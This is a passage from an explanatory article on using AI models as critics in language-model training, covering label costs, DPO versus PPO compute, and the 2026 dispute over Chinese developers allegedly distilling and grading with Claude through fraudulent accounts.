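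None of these papers discloses which critics trained the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models, how strong those critics were compared with the policy, or how often the developers updated them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that leading laboratories routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones, but this describes the larger model as a teacher and doesn't identify the critic. An outsider can't tell from this work whether the strongest models learn from a copy of themselves, an older model, a specialised reward model or a mixture of these.

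### The price of a label

Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 at about $10,000. That is a little under 4 cents for each of the 271,409 pairs in the 8B model's preference data. Lambert's estimate for an AI label is lower, at less than a cent, probably because GPT-4o had to rate four answers on four qualities to produce each Tülu 3 pair. At a dollar each, human labels for the same number of pairs would have cost more than $270,000.

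AI labels are cheap compared with human labels, but not necessarily cheaper than example answers from the same model. Providers usually charge more for each token a model writes than for each one it reads. Suppose writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, a prompt has 200 tokens, an answer has 500 and the critic's instructions have 300. The table gives costs as multiples of the price of reading one token.

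| Output from the strong model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example answer | 200 | 500 | 2,200 |
| A one-token verdict on two answers | 1,500 | 1 | 1,504 |
| The same verdict in both orders | 3,000 | 2 | 3,008 |
| A verdict with a 300-token explanation | 1,500 | 300 | 2,700 |

A careful label therefore costs slightly more here than an example answer, even without the cost of producing the two answers to compare. This strengthens the case for trying imitation first, as Sharma and colleagues advise, at least for a policy that still has much to learn from examples.

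An example answer that includes 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 42,200 units. A critic that reads only the final answers can still give a verdict using 1,504, about 28 times fewer. However, a developer can reuse an example answer many times, while reinforcement learning needs a new score for every answer the policy generates.

The labels may also be a small part of the total training cost. Ai2 compared DPO with PPO for Tülu 3, using a reward model trained on the same preference data. DPO took about 4 hours on one computing node, while PPO took about 28 hours on two, or about 14 times as much computing time. PPO also scored slightly lower, although Ai2 did little to tune it and thinks more work could have improved the result.

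### Terms of use and the dispute over distillation

Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, as Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). These restrictions can affect AI feedback because a critic's scores are outputs, although people usually discuss them in connection with distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer who runs an open-weight critic, as Ai2 did with Qwen3 32B, doesn't depend on another company's service for scores, though open models have their own licences.

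Anthropic's February 2026 account is direct evidence that the issue extends to critics. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it alleges that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributes the activity to them based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

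Most of the alleged activity aimed to copy skills such as programming and using software tools. But Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude, a stronger model, as a critic, by having it grade against rubrics so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The post doesn't compare the resulting model with one trained without Claude's grades. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the matter, since it competes with DeepSeek and supports tighter export controls on advanced chips.

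Anthropic counts just over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek for all purposes. Even if DeepSeek had used every exchange to grade one answer, the grades would have covered only about 590 steps of a GRPO run with 256 answers per step, roughly half the length of the longest runs by Liu and colleagues. The grades would have been more useful as training data for a reward model, which could then have scored any number of new answers. UltraFeedback, which was enough to train Zephyr, has only about 64,000 prompts.

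Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, calls DeepSeek's use quite small and the effect of the three operations very mixed. It adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much more use went undetected or how much they relied on other American models.

The dispute widened on September 8, 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Reuters reported that in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the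 gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.
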